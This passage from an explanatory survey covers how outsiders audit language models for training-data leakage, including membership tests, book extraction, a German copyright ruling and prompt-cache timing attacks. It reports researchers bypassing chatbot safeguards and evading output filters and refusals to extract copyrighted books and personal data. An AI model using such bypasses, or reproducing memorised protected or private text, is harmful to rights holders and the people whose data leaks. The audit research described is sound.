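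Even with a low false positive rate, the test may still miss a company that trained on the data. The company may filter out meaningless strings, or the model may not remember one that occurred only once. The tester also needs the model's probability for every candidate string, which the companies behind GPT-5 and Claude do not supply. The tester could estimate these probabilities by sampling, but the word-level test needed about 1,000 requests for each short passage, and ranking the candidates would require similar sampling for each one.

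Watermarks avoid this difficulty because the tester can look for them in generated text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the writer uses software that slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a text contains 28 green words when about nine would be expected by chance. The probability of this happening by chance is about one in 14 trillion. They report that a watermark is detectable when it covers as little as 5% of the training text. That share may be realistic for a model fine-tuned on one company's documents, but hardly any publisher supplies 5% of the data for a large general model.

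Neither kind of mark helps with text that is already public. For such text, Zhang and colleagues consider long verbatim reproduction the remaining sound way to prove membership.

### Random strings that were there already

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, noticed that many web pages already contain suitable marks. These are random-looking strings that software produces for practical purposes, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and hashes that identify files. The Pile and Dolma, another public dataset, each contain more than 20,000 of them.

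The tester generates new strings in the same format to use as comparison text. An Ethereum wallet address, for example, is effectively a random 160-bit number, so the tester can generate as many new ones as needed, with practically no chance that any of them exists in the data. Before the real address was published, each new address was as likely as the real one. The tester doesn't have to plant strings in the training data or retrain the model.

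Rossi and colleagues took 100 real strings from each set of texts under test and generated 127 alternatives to each string. They ranked every real string among its alternatives using a combination of several membership scores. If the model did not train on the texts, the ranks should spread evenly from first to last, and a standard statistical test checks whether they do.

The method was tested on three Pythia models and one from the OLMo family, whose training data are public. It flagged all 31 pairings of a model with a set of its training texts, and none of the seven pairings with held-out texts. Seven is too few to confirm a false positive rate near 1%, but the theoretical argument also supports the method.

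The test's strength comes from combining many strings. For the largest Pythia model, the best single score distinguished real strings from alternatives with an AUC of 71.8% on code from GitHub, but only about 51% on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With 100 strings, the combined test flagged both sources. Someone checking for one short letter or poem will rarely have such a set of strings.

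The alternatives must have exactly the same format as the real strings. When Rossi and colleagues generated strings that differed in details such as upper and lower case, the test flagged texts that the model had not trained on. A well-known wallet address may also appear on hundreds of other pages, so a high rank shows that the address was probably in the data, but not that the company took it from the pages under test.

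The same strings can stand in for canaries when a developer has declared a differential privacy guarantee. If the tester has to pick the real string from c candidates, and the guarantee holds with δ at zero, each guess is right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{c - 1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

With two candidates, this is the coin-flip limit that Steinke and colleagues used. More candidates make a correct guess more informative. Rossi and colleagues used 197 strings. With that many, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence that ε is at least 4.2 if each string had one alternative, and at least 7.6 if it had 31. They tested this on small Pythia models that they had fine-tuned with protective noise. More alternatives helped when the declared ε was large, but fewer worked better when it was small, because picking the right string from many is harder.

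All these experiments used the model's own probabilities. Natural identifiers remove the need for planted marks and for a second model, but they don't yet give an outsider a test that works from text alone.

### Similar examples instead of other models

The strongest membership tests need reference models, which show how predictable a record is even without training on it. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, get a rough estimate of this from the model under test. They show it examples that closely resemble the record and check whether its confidence on the record is unusually high by comparison.

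These neighbours must be similar enough to the record to be informative about it, but if they are too similar, the model's memory of the record may carry over to them and hide the signal. Rita and colleagues either searched held-out data for similar examples or used an image generator to produce variations.

Rita and colleagues used images as neighbours and tested image classifiers that report confidence scores. Across three datasets and three training methods, their approach generally gave stronger results than the scoring in Steinke and colleagues' one-run audit. However, Rita and colleagues deliberately gave the records wrong labels to make them easy to detect, and reported the best result over many settings of the image generator.

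They did not test language models, and an older version of the idea for text has performed less well. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, comparing a passage with slightly altered copies gave an average AUC of 66.7% on the shortest Wikipedia passages, slightly above the 65.0% from the model's prediction error alone. On MIMIR, with the largest Pythia model, the comparison did worse than prediction error alone, at 69.7% against 74.4%.

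Using neighbours may give a better score, but it doesn't resolve Zhang and colleagues' objection either. The tester still has only one model, and the comparison involves no random choice, so the false positive rate for a particular text remains unknown.

### The strongest tests with known training data

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 language models with between 10 million and one billion parameters. For each experiment, they trained every model on its own random half of a pool of web texts, so any given text was in the training data of about half the models. This gave them a comparison that outsiders lack, between members and non-members from the same source.

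One membership test used 128 reference models, some trained on the text being tested and some not. It compared the target model's prediction error on the text with the errors of both groups to see which group the target resembled more. Doubling the reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so the test was probably close to its limit.

Under typical conditions, where each model trains on its data once and the amount of data suits its size, the highest AUC was 69.9%, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was 55.3%. Size did not have a consistent effect in these experiments, but when Hayes and colleagues trained all models on the same amount of data, larger ones leaked more.

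Repeating the training data made membership easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 62.0% after one pass through a dataset and 74.4% after two passes through half of it. Ten passes raised the AUC for a larger model from 57.3% to 79.7%. Texts that came late in training were easier to detect than early ones, and long texts were often easier than short ones.

Even the most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be members of one model's data, 287 were not. Results for individual texts were also unstable. Retraining with the data in a different order could change the verdict, and for many members the test was right only about half the time. (None of the 713 members it had found among those 1,000 texts could be extracted with any meaningful probability.)

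Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what weaker tests could achieve in the same setting. The word-level test is much weaker, since it uses no reference models and estimates probabilities from only ten samples per word, yet it reported an AUC of 91.0% on GPT-5-Chat. Some of the gap between the two results could reflect real leakage. GPT-5-Chat is probably far larger than any model Hayes and colleagues trained, and copies of Wikipedia text are common on the web, so it may have processed the same passages many times. But the test's members and non-members were also about nine years apart. Until someone repeats the experiment with passages that differ only in membership, nobody can say how much of the 91.0% comes from the training data and how much from the difference in dates.

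## Verbatim reproduction as evidence of leakage

Zhang and colleagues made an exception for long verbatim reproduction because it needs no second model. If a chatbot prints several hundred words of a novel that nobody supplied in the conversation, the text was almost certainly in its training data. The strength of this evidence depends on the passage's length and predictability, and on whether the words could have come from somewhere other than the training data.

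### Why one long match can be enough

Suppose a model has never trained on a passage but gives each correct next token a probability of 50%, which is high for original prose. Its probability of writing 50 tokens of the passage, or about 38 words, would be 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in 1.1 quadrillion. A trillion attempts would have only about one chance in a thousand of producing those words. Training on the passage would explain a match far better. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extracting books from production language models* that a model can only memorise text it trained on, so demonstrating extraction also demonstrates membership in the training data.

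The calculation fails for predictable text. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% will reproduce a 50-token passage about 60% of the time. Many models could do this for a multiplication table without having memorised any particular page. Stock phrases in contracts and business letters are less predictable than a multiplication table, but a model can still partly guess them without having memorised a specific document.

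When a passage is quoted all over the web, a match shows that the model was trained on the words but doesn't identify their source. A famous opening paragraph may have come from reviews and study guides. Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the passages they recovered were in the training data, and they extend the claim to a whole book only where they recovered nearly all of it.

A match is not evidence of leakage if the text was in the prompt or if the model found it with a search tool while answering. An auditor therefore needs to know everything the model received, including stored instructions and search results, but a company's service may not show these.

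### How researchers count reproduction

The most common test prompts the model with 50 tokens of known training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Google used this test on VaultGemma. With greedy decoding, each passage gives a yes-or-no result.

A pass-or-fail result hides passages that a model reproduces only sometimes. When software draws tokens at random, the model has some probability p of writing the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens. The chance of at least one match in n independent samples is

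$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If p is 1%, a single sample will probably miss the passage, but the chance that at least one sample contains it is 63% with 100 samples, 95% with 300, and 99.3% with 500. An audit that takes only a few samples can therefore miss a leak that someone who repeats the request hundreds of times would almost certainly find.

An auditor can calculate p directly from the token probabilities but can only estimate it from sampled text. If 299 samples contain no match, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below 1% for that prompt.

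Long passages are harder to reproduce in one piece. If p is 1% for a 50-token continuation, the average probability per token is about 91%. At the same rate, a 100-token continuation would appear about once in 10,000 samples. Exact matching also becomes too strict, since one changed word in a chapter would count as a failure.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore count near-verbatim blocks. Their software finds runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and in the model's output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins neighbouring blocks up to ten words apart and discards any with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is

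$$\text{near-verbatim recall} = \frac{\text{matching words in the remaining blocks}}{\text{all words in the book}}.$$

In one passage of *Frankenstein*, small differences broke the match into several runs, which the software joined into a block of 141 matching words. A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* contained only short runs, so it scored zero. The method also misses text that the model reproduces out of order. Ahmed and colleagues accept these omissions because they would rather undercount than include coincidental matches.

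### Books from commercial chatbots

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract gigabytes of training data from language models (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). After they bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards, it emitted training data at 150 times its normal rate. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only sequences of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a collection of text the company had probably used, as Ahmed and colleagues explain. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

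In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They gave the model a short opening from each book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more without supplying further text. They bypassed the safeguards of two models to get started, and chose settings for all four that avoided output filters. The table shows their best run for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

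| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block | Cost of continuing | Safeguards bypassed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the settings differed between models. Even the low percentages amount to a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, is about 3,700 words.

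*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States, but most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that earlier work had shown Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had highly memorised, so the results are weak evidence about a typical book. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

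In a check using a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the cutoff dates of all four models, none of the models continued the opening correctly. However, they also all failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel from a collection of pirated books that has circulated among AI developers. Failure at this step therefore doesn't show whether a book was missing from the training data or the model was trained on it but did not memorise it.

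Counting verbatim matches also misses paraphrased leaks. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot but scored zero. Zero may be the right score in an audit of verbatim copying, but an audit for private information would need another measure, since a model can disclose a diagnosis without repeating a sentence from the medical record.

### Personal data in generated code

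Names, passwords and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens, so a match is weaker evidence of leakage. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such data in code written by three OpenAI models and two DeepSeek models, using indirect requests that were less likely to trigger refusals.

They did not know what the models had trained on, so they searched for each suspicious string on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They kept strings with between one and 100 results, and two researchers then checked whether the matching pages contained real personal data. The table gives averages per model.

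| Stage | OpenAI models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Requests the model accepted | 3,642 | 4,146 |
| Candidates that another AI model judged plausible | 1,489 | 1,457 |
| Candidates with 1 to 100 results on GitHub | 302 | 195 |
| Candidates that the researchers confirmed | 106 | 80 |

The human check removed well over half of the strings that had passed the GitHub search, so an automated count would have greatly exaggerated the leakage.

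Ge and colleagues call their totals a conservative lower bound, because some of the original code may have changed or disappeared since training. But coincidental matches could inflate the totals. Dates of birth had the highest confirmed rate for the OpenAI models, at 5% of requests. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so an invented one can easily match a real person's, while a long secret key is much less likely to match by chance.

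The prompts also contained realistic samples of personal data, some taken from leaks confirmed in earlier runs. A string that the model copied from those samples would not be evidence of memorisation, however often it appeared on GitHub.

### When the service withholds the text

A provider can train a model to refuse requests for protected text, or run a filter that blocks such text after the model has written it. Ahmed and colleagues encountered both. In early runs, Gemini's interface sometimes stopped returning text and linked to a page about safeguards against reciting copyrighted material. Such an interruption probably means the model had begun to reproduce a protected passage.

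GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, but this didn't show that it had memorised only one chapter. The model sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one, and Ahmed and colleagues could recover different text by starting from other chapters.

An audit that finds nothing in a filtered service shows only that the service did not reveal the text in response to those prompts at that time. The model may still contain the text, and the service could reveal it if the company changes the filter. A working filter does protect people against leaks to ordinary users, but testing only the filtered service does not test a claim about the model itself, such as the claim of anonymity that the EDPB's opinion covers.

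Even without a filter, a chatbot may fail to reproduce memorised text in the standard 50-token test because its later training taught it to answer questions rather than continue text. Ahmed and colleagues consider the test generally ineffective on chatbots for this reason, although the memorised text is still in the model.

### Nine song lyrics in a Munich court

*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), better known as GEMA v OpenAI, is a decision by the German court LG München I on what reproduced text proves. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced with some changes. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

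GEMA's lawyers had asked plain questions, such as what the words of a named song were. The models did not search the web, and in the tests that used custom assistants, the lawyers had switched off the search function. The assistants' instructions described them as experts who could reproduce lyrics in full, but did not contain the lyrics. The lyrics in the replies therefore had to come from the models.

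OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the output. To show that a user could do this, it submitted a prompt with 13 small puzzles whose answers, joined together, formed four lines from two of the songs. The court thought the example helped GEMA, because GEMA's short questions did not spell out the lyrics in this way. The court also ruled out that the model had produced the lyrics by chance, because they were too long and complex.

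Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data, which is the hardest thing for an outside auditor to establish. The court held that when the training data is known, comparing it with the output of simple prompts can prove memorisation if the text is long enough. It said that in other cases researchers can examine how certain the model is of its output. A writer whose text is private and whose opponent denies using it would find it harder to prove their case.

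The court concluded that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even though the text was spread across their weights. It compared this with an MP3 file, which stores a song in compressed form. It added that a copy still counts as one even if retrieving it is difficult or requires full access to the weights. On that reasoning, an output filter would not remove the copy in the model. The court also held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's replies, because simple questions had produced them.

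OpenAI appealed, and MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* reports that the appeal may settle whether memorisation inside a model counts as reproduction. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno, as *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported. That ruling was not final either. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court reasoned that a model contains a copy if someone can get the original out of it, which directly contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

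In the two American cases that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had not presented compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works.

### Comparison with models that never saw the document

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced a measure that discounts what a model would have known anyway. It brings back the paired comparison by asking how much better models perform on a document when that document was in their training data. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition as

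$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[L(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[L(A(S'), x)\big],$$

where A(S) is the model that training procedure A produces from a random subset S of the data, and L is that model's accuracy on document x. The first term is the average over models that trained on x, and the second is the average over models that did not.

Suppose models trained on a particular page containing a national anthem predict 92% of the anthem's words correctly, and models trained without that page predict 90%. The page's counterfactual memorisation is only 2 percentage points, because the models learned the anthem elsewhere. If the figures for a sports club's list of fees are 70% and 15%, its counterfactual memorisation is 55 points, and most of the accuracy of the models trained on the list comes from having seen it.

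According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the original experiments used 400 models trained on different subsets. The same models can be used for many documents, as in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. High-scoring documents tended to be unusual ones, such as tables, lists, multilingual text and text in capital letters.

The survey notes that counterfactual memorisation resembles differential privacy, which also compares training with and without one record. But a differential privacy guarantee covers every record and every pair of neighbouring datasets, whereas counterfactual memorisation is an average for one document over the subsets the researchers sampled.

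The result also depends on what the researchers remove. A publisher would want every copy of a book removed, as near access-freeness requires for its safe model. For one person's records, the right comparison may be to remove everything that mentions that person.

When a model reproduces a long passage of original prose, the comparison adds little to the evidence that the model saw the words. It would help more with the dates of birth in Ge and colleagues' study, because models that never saw a person's record might produce the same date just as often. But the comparison requires retraining, and even the original experiments used models and training sets orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3's.

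## Which parts of the processor method carry over to a hidden model

*Revizor* treats a hardware trace as the result of the program, its input data and the chip's hidden state. The tester chooses the program and the data, and can reproduce the hidden state by repeating a fixed sequence of runs. Someone who audits a language model through a company's service chooses only the prompt and cannot control the training data, which is the secret, or the state of the company's servers.

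### Who sets the secret

Revizor ran over 200 programs an hour with several hundred inputs each, so the tester could change the secret hundreds of times in about 18 seconds. In an audit of a deployed model, the secret is the training data, and the auditor can't change it because training is already over. The tests that do vary the secret all depend on an earlier step, such as planting records, training paired models or putting random strings into a text. Better statistics can't replace the comparison that such a step makes possible.

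### What a reply may reveal

An emulator computes what each run on a chip may reveal, so a processor tester can report a violation without judging whether the leaked information is sensitive. No published tool appears to do the same for free text. Such a tool would have to compute, from a prompt and a set of training data, what the reply may reveal about each record. Suppose a model trained on a local newspaper says that a particular shopkeeper was once fined. The fact might be common knowledge in the town, or it might come from one article that the newspaper later withdrew. The reply is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the text can distinguish them. Near access-freeness comes closest to a computable rule, but applying it requires a second model that had no access to the work in question.

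Without a rule, it is also hard to choose pairs. An auditor might ask a model about two people, only one of whom appears in its training data, but the replies could differ simply because one person is better known.

Some auditors do have a reference to compare with. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared commercial versions of Meta's Llama models with the weights that Meta had released. This checks whether a company serves the model it advertises, not whether that model leaks training data. A company that serves the released weights unchanged will pass even if those weights can reproduce a private letter.

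### When no two replies match

Revizor's statistical comparison relies on the same few hardware traces recurring. Suppose an auditor collects N replies in each of two samples, and all 2N texts are different. Each text then occurs once in one sample and never in the other, so its average count is ½. Its contribution to χ² is

$$\frac{(1-\tfrac12)^2}{\tfrac12} + \frac{(0-\tfrac12)^2}{\tfrac12} = 1.$$

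Adding up all the texts gives χ² = 2N, so χ²/N = 2. This is 40 times Microsoft's default cut-off of 0.05 and the highest value the formula can produce. The result is the same whether the samples come from two unrelated models or from one model asked the same question throughout. Revizor would report a violation either way. (Dividing by the total number of replies instead would give 1, which is still far above the cut-off.)

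Larger samples don't help as long as the texts keep differing. The result would be 2 at every stage, so Revizor's repeated checks, which normally remove false alarms, would confirm this one. A few matching texts wouldn't prevent this. If no text occurred more than once in a sample, 97.5% of the replies would need a match in the other sample to bring the result down to the cut-off.

A corrected version of the statistic, which Gao and colleagues included in their comparison, fails in the opposite way. It subtracts the part of the difference that small counts produce by chance, and a text that occurs only once then contributes

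$$\frac{(1-0)^2 - 1 - 0}{1 + 0} = 0.$$

The total is zero even for two completely different models. A permutation test doesn't fix either version, because shuffling the replies between the samples leaves every text occurring once and the statistic unchanged. A test that counts only exact matches can't detect a difference between models if no reply ever repeats.

One solution is to restrict the output. *AgentProv* (2026) examines which tool a model chooses from a fixed list when it acts as an agent. The same choices recur, so the test can compare how often each occurs and, with enough samples, detect any difference. But this approach misses anything the model might disclose in ordinary prose.

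### Tests made for text

Gao and colleagues count partial matches instead. They line up two replies to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. If s(A, B) is the average count for one reply from sample A and one from sample B, and s(A, A) and s(B, B) are the averages for two different replies within a sample, the distance between the samples is

$$s(A,A) + s(B,B) - 2\,s(A,B).$$

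Suppose one model writes "the red cat" and "the red dog", while another writes "the blue cat" and "the blue dog". No reply repeats, so χ²/N is 2. Replies from the same model agree in two positions, and replies from different models agree in 1.5 on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. For two samples from the same model, the distance would average zero. The auditor can judge whether a distance is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the replies between the samples or by drawing many pairs of samples from the reference model.

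In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten replies of up to 50 tokens for each. The altered models had weights stored at lower precision or a watermark in their output. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected the alterations in a median of 77.4% of trials. It detected a small reduction in numerical precision much less often.

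They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each is one model served by one company) in summer 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This is a true relational test of hosted models from text alone, but it needs a trustworthy reference. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test that compares one reply from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the model, and it has the same requirement. Nobody outside the company has such a copy of a closed model.

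The test is also better at detecting broad changes than rare leaks. If a model reveals a private sentence in 1% of its replies to some prompt, a sample of ten replies has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Even when the sentence appears, it may barely change an average over 250 replies. An auditor who knew the sentence would do better to search for it directly.

A detected difference doesn't identify the data behind it either, because training on one kind of text can change a model's writing on unrelated subjects. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code for one pass through the data, their test could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

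### The effect of one training example

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs far less text. It searches for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With greedy decoding, most prompts give the same first token every time, but near a tie, tiny numerical differences can change which token the model outputs. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then outputs only one of the two tokens.

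To find such prompts, they send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that give more than one answer. They sample each kept prompt 50 times as a baseline. Later they sample five prompts three times each and compare the results with the baseline. In tests on nine open models, this detected even a single training step on one example, with an AUC of 87% for telling changed models from unchanged ones.

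One training example can therefore detectably change the output, which strict noninterference forbids. But the experiment is far from a leakage test, because the researchers compared the model immediately before and after the training step, and the changed token may not have revealed anything about the example. In ordinary training, billions of later examples and randomness could hide the effect.

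### The same prompt on a busy server

Sampling is the most obvious reason that replies vary. An auditor can often switch it off by setting the temperature to zero, which selects greedy decoding, but replies can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large open model at temperature zero received the same request for a biography of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. It produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

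The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 twice still gives 1,230, but adding the two 4s first and then 1,230 gives 1,240. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore get different replies depending on how many other requests are in the batch.

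This would make Revizor's cut-off fail even without sampling. For two samples from the same source, χ² averages roughly the number of different outputs observed. With 320 replies in each sample and up to 80 different outputs, χ²/N would be about 0.2, four times the cut-off.

Hardware also affects how consistent token probabilities are. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that they were more consistent with larger batches, may be less consistent with more graphics processors, and varied slightly more on one type of processor than on another. Outsiders generally can't tell which hardware processed their request.

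*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that these effects are negligible when a token's probability is near 0 or 1 but significant when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. This probably makes verbatim extraction more repeatable than membership testing, because a model that has memorised a passage assigns most of its tokens a probability close to 1, while membership tests often depend on small differences between less certain predictions.

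Thinking Machines also fixed the problem with software that always adds numbers in the same order, which made all 1,000 replies identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. But only the company that runs the servers can install the software, so auditors have to take repeated measurements instead, much as Revizor's developers did when microcode made hardware traces vary.

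### Changes that nobody announced

Repeated measurements are useful only if the model stays the same between them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply. The probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fluctuated around stable averages. At some other endpoints, the averages shifted suddenly and stayed at the new level. The researchers counted 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

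The researchers had no official record of changes to check against, so they counted a shift only if it exceeded the endpoint's usual variation by at least 12 standard deviations. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. On average, the researchers found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long audit has about a 7% chance of spanning a change.

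The text-only method of Chauvin and colleagues detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. That is a higher rate, but the endpoints were selected differently and the detection method was different. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Replies from before and after that date would therefore have come from different models.

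An auditor can reduce the risk by alternating between the two kinds of request, so that a change affects both equally. This works when the comparison is between two kinds of prompt, but not when it is between last month's replies and this month's.

### Any leak or a particular leak

Random search works on chips because one hardware flaw shows up in many programs. Whether the same is true of a language model depends on the claim being tested. If a company says that its model never reproduces training text, any reproduced passage refutes it, and Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of such text, which suggests that these passages can be plentiful. But if a person wants to know whether a model will reveal one particular medical record, finding other leaks won't answer the question, and perhaps only a few prompts bring that record out.

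Random search can work on hosted models when the behavior sought is common. Chauvin and colleagues found near-ties within 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. But a prompt that produced a near-tie on one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to produce one on a different model. A processor tester who reruns an old test program on a new chip has some reason to expect a similar flaw, whereas a prompt that exposes a leak in one model may be useless on another trained on different data.

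Processors can be tested much faster than hosted models. Oleksenko and colleagues' campaigns took about 2,600 measurements a second. The word-level membership test on GPT-5-Chat cost roughly 0.11 cents per request. At that price, matching the campaigns' 20 billion measurements would cost about $22 million, and providers' rate limits would also slow the work. Auditors of hosted models therefore usually start from documents they already suspect.

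### A paired test that works on hosted models

The processor method carries over much better when the secret is another user's prompt. Many companies use prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the model can start its reply sooner. If customers share a cache, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

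Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for shared caching in September and October 2024. They used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. In half of the trials, the victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent one that shared the first 95%. In the other half, the attacker sent a new random prompt. They timed the responses to 250 attacker prompts of each kind, in random order. Without shared caching, the two sets of times should have the same distribution.

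Reply times rarely repeat exactly, just like long texts, but they can be put in order. For every time t, the researchers compared the share of requests in each group that had received a first token by then. Their statistic, from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, is the largest gap:

$$D = \max_t \big[F_{\text{shared}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t)\big],$$

where each F is the share of requests answered by time t. They required a p-value below one in 100 million, with a further correction for running several tests. For 250 timings in each group, this takes a gap of about 28 percentage points. The strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, at the risk of missing slight differences.

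They first checked for caching within one account, then between accounts in the same organisation, and finally between unrelated customers.

| Widest sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
| Between unrelated customers | Llama models at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate; an OpenAI embedding model at both OpenAI and Microsoft Azure |
| Within one organisation | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
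| No caching detected | All tested models at Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI and Together; GPT-4o mini at Azure |

For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the results matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, which is much like a leakage contract because it permits timing differences within an organisation but not between organisations. Gu and colleagues therefore did not count the permitted sharing as a vulnerability. They considered sharing between unrelated customers a risk and informed the companies, at least five of which made changes.

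The test also missed DeepSeek's cache. The service reports how many tokens it has taken from its cache, which confirmed that the test was producing cache hits, but the test found no significant difference in timing. The cache may have saved too little time to measure.

Each test cost between $1.69 and $8.44 at the most expensive setting, in which the victim sent each prompt 25 times, probably because some services spread requests over several servers with separate caches. The timings also showed that OpenAI's embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers, could reuse the start of a prompt even when the ending changed. This implies that the model reads text in one direction only, which OpenAI had not published.

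Detecting a shared prompt is much easier than recovering an unknown one. To reconstruct a prompt token by token, an attacker would have to identify each additional cached token from a tiny timing difference. Repeating a measurement doesn't help, because the attacker's first attempt caches the guess. Gu and colleagues could not carry out a practical attack of this kind, but they don't rule one out.

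Another timing channel can reveal the topic of a prompt to someone watching the network. Services usually send replies a few tokens at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering from this traffic. Extrapolating from a much smaller test set, they project that for 17 of the 28 models tested, an eavesdropper could pick out at least 5% to 20% of such conversations without false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have since introduced defences.

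Both studies concern what users type into a service, so an auditor could learn nothing about the model's training data from even a perfect result in either. They do show that hidden internals alone don't prevent relational testing. Gu and colleagues could set both values of the secret within seconds and measure a quantity that is easy to compare, whereas an auditor of training data can usually do neither.

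### How much access an audit needs

It is disputed whether outside access is enough for a serious audit. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call that claim unsubstantiated. They argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without correcting the underlying fault. With only outside access, auditors also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.

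The first objection applies equally to processors, and Revizor still found serious flaws in them. The point about filters is stronger for leakage, because a model may contain text that a filter blocks today.

Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors a model's internals, training data, documentation and internal test results. The training data is probably the most valuable of these for a leakage audit, because auditors could check whether a record was used in training instead of guessing. But even with the data and the weights, they would not have a model trained without that record.

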